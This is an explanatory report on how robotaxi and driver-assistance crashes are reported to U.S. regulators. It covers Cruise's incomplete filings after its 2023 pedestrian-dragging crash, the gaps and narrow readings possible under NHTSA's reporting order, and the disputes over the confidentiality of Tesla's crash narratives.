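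For the second report, the paralegal asked colleagues on Slack for any updates, especially on the woman's condition. An employee who dealt with the police answered, "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he meant there were no updates at all, found nothing new in the incident database, and filed the same narrative with a statement that there were no updates. Cruise's procedure did not require a lawyer to review a report unless the paralegal thought something had changed. According to Quinn Emanuel, he filed it on October 10, but NHTSA's September 2024 consent order with Cruise gives the date as October 11. By either date, Forbes had published details of the crash that the report left out.

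Cruise filed its third report after the DMV suspended its permits on October 24. GM urged Cruise to recheck its filings, and Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, asked for a copy of the first report, which he had not read. Bleich told staff to add the car's second movement. Rubenstein thought this was unnecessary because Cruise was about to describe the movement in a recall notice. After more pressure from GM, Cruise filed the corrected report on November 3.

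The table sets Cruise's main written statements about the car's movement after the impact side by side.

| Date | Audience | What Cruise wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 3 | Reporters | The car "came to a complete stop immediately" |
| October 3 | NHTSA, first report | Nothing |
| October 10 or 11 | NHTSA, second report | Nothing, with a statement that there were "no updates" |
| October 19 | CPUC | The car attempted a "minimal risk condition" by "pulling out of the lane" |
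| October 24 | The public, on its blog | The car moved, "pulling the individual forward approximately 20 feet" |
| November 3 | NHTSA, third report | The car moved, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary" |

"Minimal risk condition" is the industry's term for a safe stop after something goes wrong. Someone who read only the letter to the CPUC would have thought the car pulled over sensibly after a collision, although Cruise enclosed the full video. Even the corrected NHTSA report uses "pulling" where most people would write "dragging", while Cruise's own summary of the investigation, published the following January, uses "dragged".

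An employee later asked why Cruise had left the movement out of its written report, and suggested that someone must have decided to omit it. Rubenstein drafted a reply for a staff meeting, saying that the form was meant to tell NHTSA that a crash had happened, and that Cruise had in any case shown the agency the full video at the briefing. The claim about the video contradicted his own message of October 3. Fenrick approved the draft, but Bleich did not use it. Quinn Emanuel pointed out that Rubenstein's account of the form's purpose is hard to reconcile with the form, which asks for post-crash details. That account is still the most direct explanation of the omission from anyone involved in the report, and it does not mention lawsuits.

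### Four other reports

Under the consent order, Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed all its earlier crash reports. It found four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, that needed more detail about what the automation had done. NHTSA attached the amended versions to the order, but the order itself does not specify what each original left out.

NHTSA spent 20 months investigating whether Cruise cars braked too hard without good reason, and concluded that the cars had contributed to ten reported crashes, according to its *ODI Resume* (2024). Report 30412-3748 covers one of those ten crashes and is also one of the four amended reports. Its first version may therefore have said too little about the car's braking, though the only evidence for this is the matching report number. The final digits of the report numbers appear to count versions. If they do, Cruise had already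 revised two of the four reports once without adding the missing details.

These amendments suggest that the October reports were not an isolated case. The consent order also requires Cruise to plan for "objective reporting" that describes the automation's role in each incident, which implies that NHTSA saw a recurring problem. But Cruise chose which reports to amend after reviewing its own work, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked whether only those four needed amending. NHTSA accepted Cruise's word that the review was reasonable and agreed to release it from civil penalties over every report it had filed under the standing general order up to that date.

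### How far lawsuits explain the omissions

Within hours, Cruise staff were plainly writing to one another with litigation in mind. The name of the war room's Slack channel began with "acp", for attorney-client privilege. The colleague who asked whether the woman was under the moving car put "ACP" at the start of the question. An executive did the same when asking Wood to cut a shorter video for policymakers. Neither was asking for legal advice. Unlike the GM employees who took no notes, Cruise staff still wrote frankly, and the label may have made them feel safer doing so.

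Cruise's response to the DMV's request for video is a second reason to suspect that concerns about litigation affected what it disclosed. On October 10, the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras by midnight. According to a footnote in the report that Cruise filed, government affairs and legal staff debated on Slack whether to hand over video, which video, and when, "citing legal concerns". Cruise waited until October 13 and then showed a nine-minute video from six cameras, without the low front views that most clearly showed the impact and the second movement. When the DMV objected, Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day, ten days after NHTSA had received it. The footnote does not specify the "legal concerns", which could have been about lawsuits, but also about trade secrets, the woman's privacy or what the state might have to release to the public.

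At least one message mentions plaintiffs' lawyers. On October 12, an employee told Bleich and David Estrada, the head of government affairs, that NHTSA was about to open an investigation, and blamed pressure that "no doubt is coming from the safety advocates/trial bar". The message shows hostility toward those lawyers, but it concerns NHTSA's motives, not Cruise's, and Cruise had already filed both incomplete reports.

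The evidence for press coverage as a motive is much stronger. Cruise counted 165 pieces of coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its largest spike for any incident. The leaders who decided not to correct the public statement cited credibility and news cycles. Estrada wanted regulators to see a four-second clip of the Nissan first, to "establish clear fault of human driver". Earlier that night he had warned a colleague that the company would "get walloped by media and enemies", which suggests he was thinking about the press, even though his reason for showing the clip sounds like a defense lawyer's argument. He wrote the message about the clip before Cruise knew of the dragging.

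Fear of regulators could also have played a part. Cruise wanted the DMV's approval to expand its San Francisco fleet, and Estrada and the DMV's director had planned to discuss the expansion on October 3. That morning, Estrada emailed a summary of the crash that left out the dragging, and the two then went ahead with the meeting.

Much of the rest looks like disorganization. A different team handled each briefing, and Bleich said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Cruise had a written playbook for serious incidents, but one employee said staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". The company disbanded the war room within a day of the crash. This disorganization could produce a false statement without anyone intending it, as in the second NHTSA report, where the paralegal misread a reply and nobody checked his work.

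Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on October 3, which is the best evidence that it did not plan to deceive the agency. It is weaker evidence that Cruise was willing to let everyone else know about the dragging. NHTSA's request for the video had "CBI", for confidential business information, in its subject line, while outsiders might eventually read the narrative in Cruise's filing. Still, omitting the dragging from the narrative would have helped Cruise little in a lawsuit, because the woman's lawyers could have obtained the video in discovery.

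Legal caution sometimes made Cruise's statements more accurate. On October 13, a communications employee who was about to give another reporter the "complete stop" line checked with the legal team. A lawyer replied, "I don't think we can say this", and Cruise dropped it. Bleich later ordered the correction to NHTSA. Regulators were pressing the company by then, so the lawyers may have feared them more than any plaintiff.

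Judging by these documents, fear of lawsuits probably explains the labels and perhaps part of the three-day delay over the DMV's video. Little in them connects that fear with the omissions from the NHTSA reports. Cruise had asked Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with government, and the firm also looked at its dealings with the press, but it did not set out to study the effect of lawsuits. A company's lawyers would also be very unlikely to publish advice on how to handle the injured woman's claim, so litigation may have played a larger role, but this is unproven.

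### The law firm's finding and the company's admission

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead them. The firm found it implausible that Cruise would hide the video from the DMV on the same day it sent the video to NHTSA and played it for city officials. That is a good argument against a coordinated plan, but it does not rule out that some people noticed officials had missed the dragging and preferred not to point it out. The firm acknowledged some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed, but did not think this proved an intent to deceive.

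Quinn Emanuel acknowledged most of the limits of its finding. Its document review was unfinished. It interviewed no regulators, so for the disputed DMV briefing and the CPUC call it relied mainly on Cruise employees' memories and Cruise's files. It also missed some important witnesses. An internal interviewer's notes record that one operator at Cruise's remote support center saw the woman "flung onto hood" and described bumps that "you could see and hear", and that another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two operators only after Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. One declined to talk and the other did not respond. The layoffs, rather than lawyers, may be the reason the public lacks a firsthand account.

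Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise and GM were joint clients of Quinn Emanuel, yet the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and almost nothing from GM. Readers learn that GM urged Cruise to correct its report to NHTSA, but not who at GM did so, what they said or why. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. He thinks Quinn Emanuel was too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press. In his view, Cruise clearly misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

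Ten months later, Cruise made an admission that is hard to reconcile with its lawyers' conclusion. Federal prosecutors charged it with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the crash investigation. The company admitted the charge and accepted responsibility, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's November 2024 press release, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned Cruise's written report, which prosecutors considered inaccurate and incomplete because it left out the dragging.

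The firm's finding covers "the details" of the accident in general, but Cruise's summary described it as covering only the oral briefings of October 3. Under Cruise's description, the two documents don't conflict, because one is about what employees said and the other is about what the company filed. The firm attributed the incomplete reports to lawyers who misunderstood the form and barely supervised a paralegal.

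The documents also had different purposes and drew on different evidence. Quinn Emanuel reported that it had not found proof of intent, which is weaker than finding that there was no intent. Prosecutors could draw on the firm's work, and Cruise gave them some privileged documents, presentations and access to witnesses, so they may have seen evidence that the public has not. But they never had to prove their case, because they agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. A company facing a trial also has strong reasons to accept the wording of a charge. The press release does not name anyone who acted with the intent that Cruise admitted. The paralegal who drafted Cruise's report to regulators did not know about the dragging, so someone else would have to have had that intent.

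Even taken at face value, the admission concerns an attempt to influence a federal investigation. In this report's terms, that points to fear of a regulator rather than a litigation incentive.

### The price of the omission

The most serious consequence for Cruise was the DMV's suspension on October 24, 2023, which took its driverless cars off California's roads. The DMV cited both the danger of the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Cruise soon paused driverless service everywhere else and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and several senior lawyers and government affairs staff left the company.

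The fines were small by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine two months later. It had offered the CPUC $75,000 but paid $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* reports that the injured woman reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with GM. No jury decided her claim, and her case did not produce the documents that made the crash well known. Cruise published the Quinn Emanuel report after the DMV had suspended its permits, and the CPUC had ordered the company to file a copy. The facts therefore came out mostly because regulators had the power to keep Cruise's cars off the road, and much less because of lawsuits.

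By November 2024, Cruise was again testing cars in Phoenix and Dallas with human supervision, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. But when NHTSA closed its pedestrian investigation on January 14, 2025, its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had "ceased business operations" and had no automated cars on public roads.

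That investigation had begun with two crash reports and two social media posts. During it, Cruise identified 2,759 internal reports about avoiding pedestrians or behavior after a collision, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision. The consent order also required Cruise to tell NHTSA every 90 days how many miles its cars had driven in each zip code, what traffic violations they were known to have committed, and how their software had changed. The mileage would have supplied the exposure figures missing from the federal crash data, but Cruise stopped automated driving within four months of the order.

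## Which crashes must be reported and which never enter the record

Cruise filed its first report on the dragging within a day, but the report was incomplete. Many other crashes are never reported, because companies only have to report a crash that meets every condition in NHTSA's Standing General Order. Companies decide for themselves whether a crash meets the conditions, often before anyone at NHTSA knows it happened.

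### The order in force since June 2025

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, the current version, took effect on June 16, 2025. It requires crash reports only from companies that NHTSA has named and served, not from other companies or individual drivers.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's vehicle is involved, even if it touches nothing, when its steering, braking, acceleration or other performance contributes, or "is alleged to contribute", to another vehicle's impact. If a robotaxi stops abruptly in an intersection and two human drivers collide while swerving around it, that can be a reportable crash for the robotaxi company. The crash must also happen on a publicly accessible road in the United States.

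A crash is reportable only if the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. The crash therefore still counts if, just before impact, the driver grabs the wheel or the system switches itself off. Failed attempts to turn the system on count as engagement too. In its May renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA defends the 30 seconds as an allowance for the time it takes to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about which mode the car is in.

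The company must also have notice of the crash, which means information from any source and in any form, verified or not, including press reports, customer complaints, claims, demands and lawsuits. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore trigger the reporting deadline. Suppose a Level 2 car that transmits no data runs into a parked truck in March, and nobody tells the manufacturer. In November the driver's lawyer sends a demand letter alleging that the driver assistance was on and that the air bags deployed. The manufacturer now has five days to report a crash that was missing from the federal data for eight months. In cases like this a legal claim adds to the official record, but it also biases the record toward crashes in which somebody hired a lawyer, and the company already knows about the claim when it writes the narrative.

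Serious crashes must be reported within five days. A crash is serious if it kills someone, sends someone to a hospital for treatment, sets off an air bag or involves a vehicle hitting a vulnerable road user, meaning anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. A crash involving an ADS also qualifies if a vehicle is towed away. The consequence can affect anyone in the crash, so an air bag going off in the other car counts. The San Francisco crash qualifies on two grounds, because a vehicle hit a cyclist and the cyclist went to the hospital.

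Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if they damaged property. The report is due on the fifteenth of the following month. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, gives the example of a company that hears of a crash on November 12 and has until December 15 to report it. The company must report the crash if it reasonably expects the damage to exceed $1,000. If it expects less damage, it must report only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or struck another vehicle or an object. Companies don't have to file monthly reports for Level 2 cars, so a Level 2 crash that wrecks two cars never enters the federal data if no air bag deploys, nobody goes to a hospital and no pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is hit.

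A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks daily civil penalties from NHTSA. At $27,874 a day, a single missing report would take almost 14 years to reach the ceiling of about $139 million, so the ceiling matters mainly to a company with many violations at once. More importantly, the penalties apply only to violations. If a company's lawyers can find a sound reading of the rules under which a crash isn't reportable, the expected fine for not reporting it is close to zero, and even a small saving in liability is reason enough not to report.

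### What changed between versions

The first version, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), was dated June 29. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it on August 12, 2021, when the agency also opened an online portal for reports. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect in May 2023 and was in force when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian. The table compares the original order with the two later amendments.

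| Subject | June 2021 | May 2023 | Since June 2025 | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital trip | Report in one day, update on day ten | Same | Report in five days, update only for new information | Fewer versions of each report |
| Tow-away or air bag alone | Report in one day, update on day ten | Report in five days | Report in five days, but a tow-away counts only for an ADS | Level 2 counts fall |
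| Vulnerable road user | Counts if hit or injured, or if allegedly a cause of the crash | Same | Counts only if hit | Counts fall |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | All, monthly | Monthly, with the $1,000 threshold and its exceptions | ADS counts fall, average severity rises |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | Each reports | One report is usually enough | Report counts fall, crash counts need not |
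| Month with nothing to report | Company confirms it | Same | No filing | Silence becomes ambiguous |

For Level 2, the most important change in June 2025 was the end of the tow-away trigger, which NHTSA kept for ADS because those systems have more control over the driving. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 car that hits a barrier and is towed away if no air bag deploys and nobody is hurt. Reported Level 2 crashes would therefore drop in mid-2025 even if the cars kept crashing at the same rate. A researcher can try to make the series comparable by removing from the older files, which NHTSA archives separately, any crash that qualified only because of a tow-away. This works only to the extent that the old reports recorded injuries and air bag deployments correctly.

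The narrower test for vulnerable road users is easier to miss. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the curb, a Level 2 car brakes, and a van rear-ends the car. Under the earlier versions, the crash had to be reported within a day if someone alleged that the pedestrian had helped cause it. Now it must also meet another criterion, such as an air bag deploying. If the braking car is a robotaxi, the crash may still appear in a monthly report.

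NHTSA designed the property-damage threshold to remove crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS vehicle, and in its experience "fender bender" reports seldom lead to further action. It concedes that the automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. Braking too hard can also get a car rear-ended, and NHTSA investigated Cruise for it. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason today and the car behind does $800 of damage, nobody has to report the crash unless it also meets one of the five-day criteria. NHTSA would still receive reports of worse crashes, but a developer's early braking errors may mostly cause minor damage, and those crashes no longer have to be reported.

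The rule on duplicates reduces the number of reports but not the number of crashes, so anyone who counted reports as crashes will see a false improvement. NHTSA found that second reports added little to its investigations and sometimes confused the agency. But they also gave outsiders a way to spot possible errors. NHTSA warns on its data page that different companies sometimes reported the same crash with different values, and such a mismatch was one of the few signs in the public data that an account might be wrong. A second company must still file if it has materially different information, but that company decides whether its information qualifies.

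Companies also previously had to confirm any month in which they had nothing to report, so a company that hid a crash had to make a false statement to a federal agency. That confirmation is no longer required, and a company can now hide a crash simply by not filing. An outsider who finds no reports from a company can't tell whether it had no crashes, had only crashes below the reporting threshold, drove very little or failed to file.

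The longer deadline gives a company more time to get its first account right, without changing which crashes it must report. If the present order had applied to Cruise, the first report on the dragging would have been due on October 7, 2023, the day after Forbes published the story, instead of October 3. Somebody might have corrected the paralegal's draft by then. But Cruise would not have had to file an automatic ten-day update. A company must now update a five-day report only when it receives materially new or different information on one of nine listed fields, including the narrative, and it never has to update a monthly report. Cruise knew about the dragging before it filed anything, so its lawyers could have argued that there was no new information to add. The duty to report fully in the first place would still have applied, as would an instruction to tell NHTSA about errors.

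### The argument over burden

NHTSA says it made these changes to cut paperwork and focus on the reports that had been most useful to its investigations. Companies had complained most about the one-day deadline. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which NHTSA filed with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), summarizes their case. They said that staff had to be available on weekends and holidays, that the agency gained nothing meaningful from the speed, and that hurried reports were more likely to contain mistakes. NHTSA largely agreed, because its own follow-up often began several days later. The documented reason for the change is staffing, not lawsuits, although a company that expects to be sued may well like having four more days to choose its words.

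In its renewal papers, NHTSA expects about 110 companies to make 9,574 filings a year, including updates, and estimates that these will take 19,208 hours of work, down from its estimate of 31,319 hours for the previous version. Abolishing whole categories of filing accounts for 5,639 of the hours saved. At NHTSA's wage rates, the remaining work costs about $2.4 million a year. That averages roughly $22,000 per company, which is less than the maximum penalty for one violation on one day, though a few companies file far more than the rest. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, and the Texas Department of Transportation both questioned the estimates, and NHTSA kept them. The estimates cover only the time spent on the reports. If companies mainly fear what a report may cost them in court, a two-hour form could still look expensive to them, and these estimates would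 not include that expense.

The March 2026 notice that opened the renewal drew fourteen comments, four of them from one person. Most supported extending the order. In a summary of its comment, Consumer Reports (2026), the product-testing organization, called mandatory incident reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate". The trade group wanted the five days to be business days, and one commenter wanted Level 2 removed from the order. NHTSA refused both requests and pointed out that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

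NHTSA also rejected requests for more information. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the added burden. When commenters asked for fleet mileage, it said the order was meant to give early warning, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It rejected independent verification because checking would delay the reports. That reason makes sense for a system meant to flag crashes while the evidence is fresh, but it leaves the public data made up of first accounts that nobody outside the company has necessarily checked. NHTSA does compare them with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting what they should, and it investigates some crashes further.

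Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless it carries a valid OMB approval number. The order began under a six-month emergency approval, which NHTSA (2021) sought to replace with a longer one. OMB granted a three-year approval on March 6, 2023. When NHTSA (2026) opened the renewal on March 4, 2026, two days before that approval was due to expire, it asked for an extension of a current approval. By late May, it was requesting "reinstatement" of a previous approval in its notice, although it still called the request an extension in its supporting statement. If the approval did lapse, a company's lawyers could have argued that it owed no reports that spring. Nothing in the renewal papers suggests that any company made this argument.

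NHTSA renewed the order unchanged, and no fourth amendment appears to have followed. The third amendment, issued in April 2025, runs for three years. The agency plans to make the order a permanent regulation and says it will revisit the 30-second window when it does. In June 2026 it withdrew AV STEP, a proposed program that would have offered companies exemptions from vehicle standards in return for reporting and public disclosure, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

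### How a narrow reading drops a crash

NHTSA defined "crash" broadly in its reporting order so that companies would have few subjective calls to make. This mostly works for collisions that put someone in the hospital. In borderline cases, a company still has to interpret the order, and a lawyer who reads it narrowly can keep a crash out of the record without clearly breaking a rule.

A robotaxi's logs normally show whether its driving system was engaged, but for a privately owned Level 2 car the company may have only the driver's word that the system was on. Under the order, an allegation is enough to give a company notice of a crash and of consequences such as a death or an air bag deployment, but engagement isn't on that list. A manufacturer could argue that a driver's claim to have been using the system doesn't trigger the duty to report until there is evidence for it. But engagement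 status is one of the nine fields a company must correct later under the update rule, which implies that companies may file before they are sure. The text leaves room for the manufacturer's narrower reading, though NHTSA would probably object to it.

Reporting duties also depend on how a company classifies its system. A prototype counts as an ADS if it is "intended to function as" one in its mature form, even with a safety driver on board, and the company is the best source on what it intends. A company that describes a similar product as driver assistance does not have to file monthly reports or report tow-aways.

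Because the duty to report depends on notice, a manufacturer can comply most easily by not looking for crashes. NHTSA says a complaint or a news story can count as notice, as can telematics, the data that cars send back to the manufacturer. But the order contains no duty to search for crashes. A manufacturer that collects little data from its cars and doesn't ask owners whether the system was on will have less to report than a competitor that investigates more, so the more careful company looks worse in the public data. The manufacturer that investigates less will also have fewer documents for a plaintiff to demand in discovery.

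A report comes closest to an admission when the company's vehicle was not hit and did not hit anything. If two drivers collide while avoiding a stalled robotaxi and nobody blames it, the company must report the crash only if its vehicle contributed, which a jury would also have to decide. A report would give the injured drivers a statement in which the company appears to accept that its car played a part, and they could use that statement against it at trial. Once somebody alleges that the vehicle contributed, the company can report because of the allegation, without conceding anything. The incentive to stay silent is therefore strongest before any claim arrives, which may be the only time anybody could get a useful witness account.

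The damage threshold and the medical trigger leave similar room for interpretation. The order doesn't specify how a company should estimate damage, or whether a photograph is enough. It refers in one place to a person "being transported to a hospital" and in another to a "hospital-treated injury". Suppose a robotaxi bumps a motorist's car, and the motorist goes home with a sore neck and drives to the emergency room the next morning. That is a hospital-treated injury, but arguably the motorist was not "transported to a hospital". Under the narrower reading, a monthly report would still be due if the bump damaged anything, because an ADS struck another vehicle. If a Level 2 car had struck the motorist instead, no report would be due under that reading. The order also doesn't define a publicly accessible road, so it is open to argument whether parking garages count.

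It is unknown how often companies rely on readings of the reporting rules that let them omit crashes. An omitted crash does not appear in the dataset, and a memo justifying the omission is likely to be privileged. Even if the memo were disclosed, it might not show that fear of lawsuits was the motive, because the same reading also saves staff time.

### Events with no impact

The order covers only crashes. It doesn't apply when a robotaxi runs a red light and misses a pedestrian by a foot, or when one blocks an ambulance or drives into a construction zone without hitting anything. A researcher who relied on the federal crash data could miss such incidents completely.

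NHTSA can ask about near misses once it has opened an investigation. The internal reports that Cruise identified for NHTSA included more than 200 conflicts with pedestrians for every collision, and a dataset limited to collisions would have omitted all of those conflicts. Many may have been trivial, and a rule that required companies to report every conflict would produce an enormous number of reports. It would also give companies a reason to define a conflict narrowly or stop logging them. Still, rare accidents are hard to learn from, and the records of near misses that could help stay in company files until a regulator or a plaintiff asks for them.

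### California's gap

State reporting has gaps too. In 2023, California's system missed the best-known crash, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The state had a public form for collisions involving autonomous vehicles, but Cruise concluded that it didn't have to file one. The form applied to vehicles on testing permits, and Cruise's car was operating under a deployment permit, the kind a company gets when it moves beyond testing. The way the state had divided its permits kept the crash off the form without Cruise having to hide anything.

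As a result, the state's public collection could include a crash in which a test car with a trained driver on board scraped a parked van, but omit one in which a driverless taxi dragged a woman down the street. As companies moved from testing to commercial service, their crashes could drop out of the collection just as more people were being exposed to the cars. The decline in reports therefore did not show that the cars were becoming safer.

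The DMV's April 2026 rules address much of this. Companies with deployed vehicles must now send the department their federal crash reports, so Cruise's reading would no longer keep a crash like the dragging from it. But because the state duty is tied to the federal one, crashes below NHTSA's threshold still don't reach the DMV this way, and any future cut to the federal order would reduce what California receives. The DMV's new system-failure reports may capture some events that involve no crash. Anyone could read the company's own account of a crash on the old collision form, but the federal narrative becomes public only if the company has not claimed it as confidential.

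## How confidentiality claims and late filing thin the published reports

Even when a crash meets all of NHTSA's conditions, its report can reach the public months late or with its most useful fields blank. Tesla provides the main examples of both. It has filed about 85 percent of the industry's Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000 in all, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, and despite its name it is still Level 2 in privately owned cars.

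### How a company asks for confidentiality

A company that wants NHTSA to withhold the version, design-condition or narrative field of a crash report makes its claim under Part 512 of Title 49 of the federal regulations. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, sets out the steps. The company writes to NHTSA's chief counsel to explain why it considers the material confidential, and attaches a signed certificate. It also sends a complete copy with the confidential passages in brackets and a public copy without them. NHTSA keeps those passages private while the chief counsel decides whether to accept the claim. Anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if NHTSA refuses.

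Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. When companies were required to submit information, courts used to ask mainly whether releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about stores' food-stamp revenue. Under the new test, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, as Honda (2025) pointed out when it asked NHTSA to keep some of Honda's material confidential.

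The new test probably encourages companies to keep all their narratives secret. A company that publishes its harmless narratives and withholds the damaging ones will struggle to show that it customarily keeps narratives private, so lawyers who want to be able to withhold a damaging one later have a reason to withhold the harmless ones too. An agency must still generally foresee harm from a disclosure before it relies on an exemption, a requirement that has been in the act since 2016.

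Manufacturers sought this kind of secrecy long before Tesla. In 2006, a federal judge told NHTSA to reconsider a rule that kept tire safety data confidential (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Tire Safety Data Should Be Public, Judge Says*, 2006). Two years later, still before *Argus Leader*, an appeals court ruled that the government could not withhold key early-warning data on major crashes (Automotive Fleet, *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public*, 2008).

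### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA in 2024 for fuller data on crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla opposed the release, arguing that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. Competitors might also work out how many crashes involved each system, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Tesla supported this with a statement from Eddie Gates, its director for field reliability engineering. ArenaEV noted that the main harm Tesla described was an advantage to rivals, rather than lawsuits or a fall in its share price.

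On March 25, 2026, a federal judge in Washington mostly sided with Tesla. The judge ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's version numbers and narratives but had not justified withholding Tesla's answers about design conditions or other manufacturers' data, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*, a digest of public-records rulings. The judge accepted that releasing the version numbers and narratives would cause competitive harm, as Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported.

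The judge looked at how Tesla treats its own information, so it did not help the Post if other companies published theirs. The Post also pointed out that Tesla owners can see individual data points on their phones or touchscreens, but the judge thought this did not make the data public once Tesla had submitted them in aggregate. It also helped Tesla that NHTSA had "routinely" granted its confidentiality requests, and the judge found that Tesla had come to rely on this. The reasoning is somewhat circular, since an agency that seldom questions a company's claims makes the next claim stronger.

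According to FOIA Advisor, one harm the judge considered was that disclosure might discourage others from giving the government similar information. That argument seems weak when applied to crash reports, because companies must file them, although they could respond to disclosure by writing shorter and vaguer narratives.

### The seventeen robotaxi narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car. Because the robotaxis count as ADS vehicles, Tesla had to report their crashes separately from those of its Level 2 cars. For most of a year, it withheld the narrative for every robotaxi crash, while all other ADS operators published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

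Tesla refiled its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims in May 2026, less than two months after the ruling that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's driver-assistance narratives, and does not seem to have given a reason. The table sorts the 17 crashes using the text in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026).

| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
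| Another road user ran into the robotaxi | 8 | The robotaxi was stationary in six of these, and five were hits from behind |
| The robotaxi touched a fixed or parked object while the software was driving | 6 | Two curbs, an electrical pole, a chain, a trailer hitch and a parked tow truck |
| A remote operator drove the robotaxi into a fixed object | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph |
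| A dog ran into the robotaxi's path | 1 | The car slowed and steered away, and the dog ran off after the impact |

When Tesla's first three robotaxi crashes appeared in the federal data in 2025, Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* treated them as a bad sign for a service that had a safety monitor ready to stop the car. It also said that the missing narratives made it hard to tell how responsible the software was. The narratives now show that SUVs hit the robotaxi from behind in two of the crashes and that a remote operator was driving in the third.

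After the release, Electrek wrote that it had always suspected that most of the crashes were not the system's fault. That is true only if the count includes the crashes involving the dog or the remote operators, because other road users ran into the robotaxi in 8 of the 17. Alvarez, who was more sympathetic to Tesla, correctly stressed that speeds were low and that there were no major injuries. But low speed doesn't explain why cars in a small fleet touched six stationary objects while the software was driving.

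Neither side seems to have guessed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. Tesla had reported both as crashes with the ADS engaged, so a researcher without the narratives would probably have concluded that the software had driven into a fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote workers at other companies typically advise the software rather than drive the car. The two crashes therefore raise a safety question about Tesla's staff and equipment that a researcher could not have identified from the other fields.

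The updated reports also corrected some other fields. Tesla had at first recorded an air bag deployment and a tow in both the fence crash and the chain crash, but neither happened in either crash. The crash with the most serious injury was first reported as property damage only. An SUV had hit a robotaxi that was creeping forward at 2 mph from behind, and the safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. Electrek asks whether overcautious driving makes such collisions more likely, but Tesla's short narrative of the crash doesn't contain enough information to answer that.

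Tesla apparently still publishes these narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Dallas in September 2026, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a rider "alleged they sought medical care".

### Matching the Level 2 reports to known deaths

Tesla has not done the same for its Level 2 cars. In October 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. On November 18, Hill and Parkinson still described the federal records as redacted.

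Electrek has tried to get around the confidentiality claims by matching the reports to deaths covered in the local press. Tesla does not redact the city, month, vehicle model, road type, speed before the crash or time of day. Electrek converts the time from UTC to local time and compares it with the time the police gave. It then checks the city, the vehicle and the fatal outcome, and makes sure no other crash that month fits. By October 15 it had matched nine fatal crashes. None of the original coverage had mentioned Autopilot or FSD.

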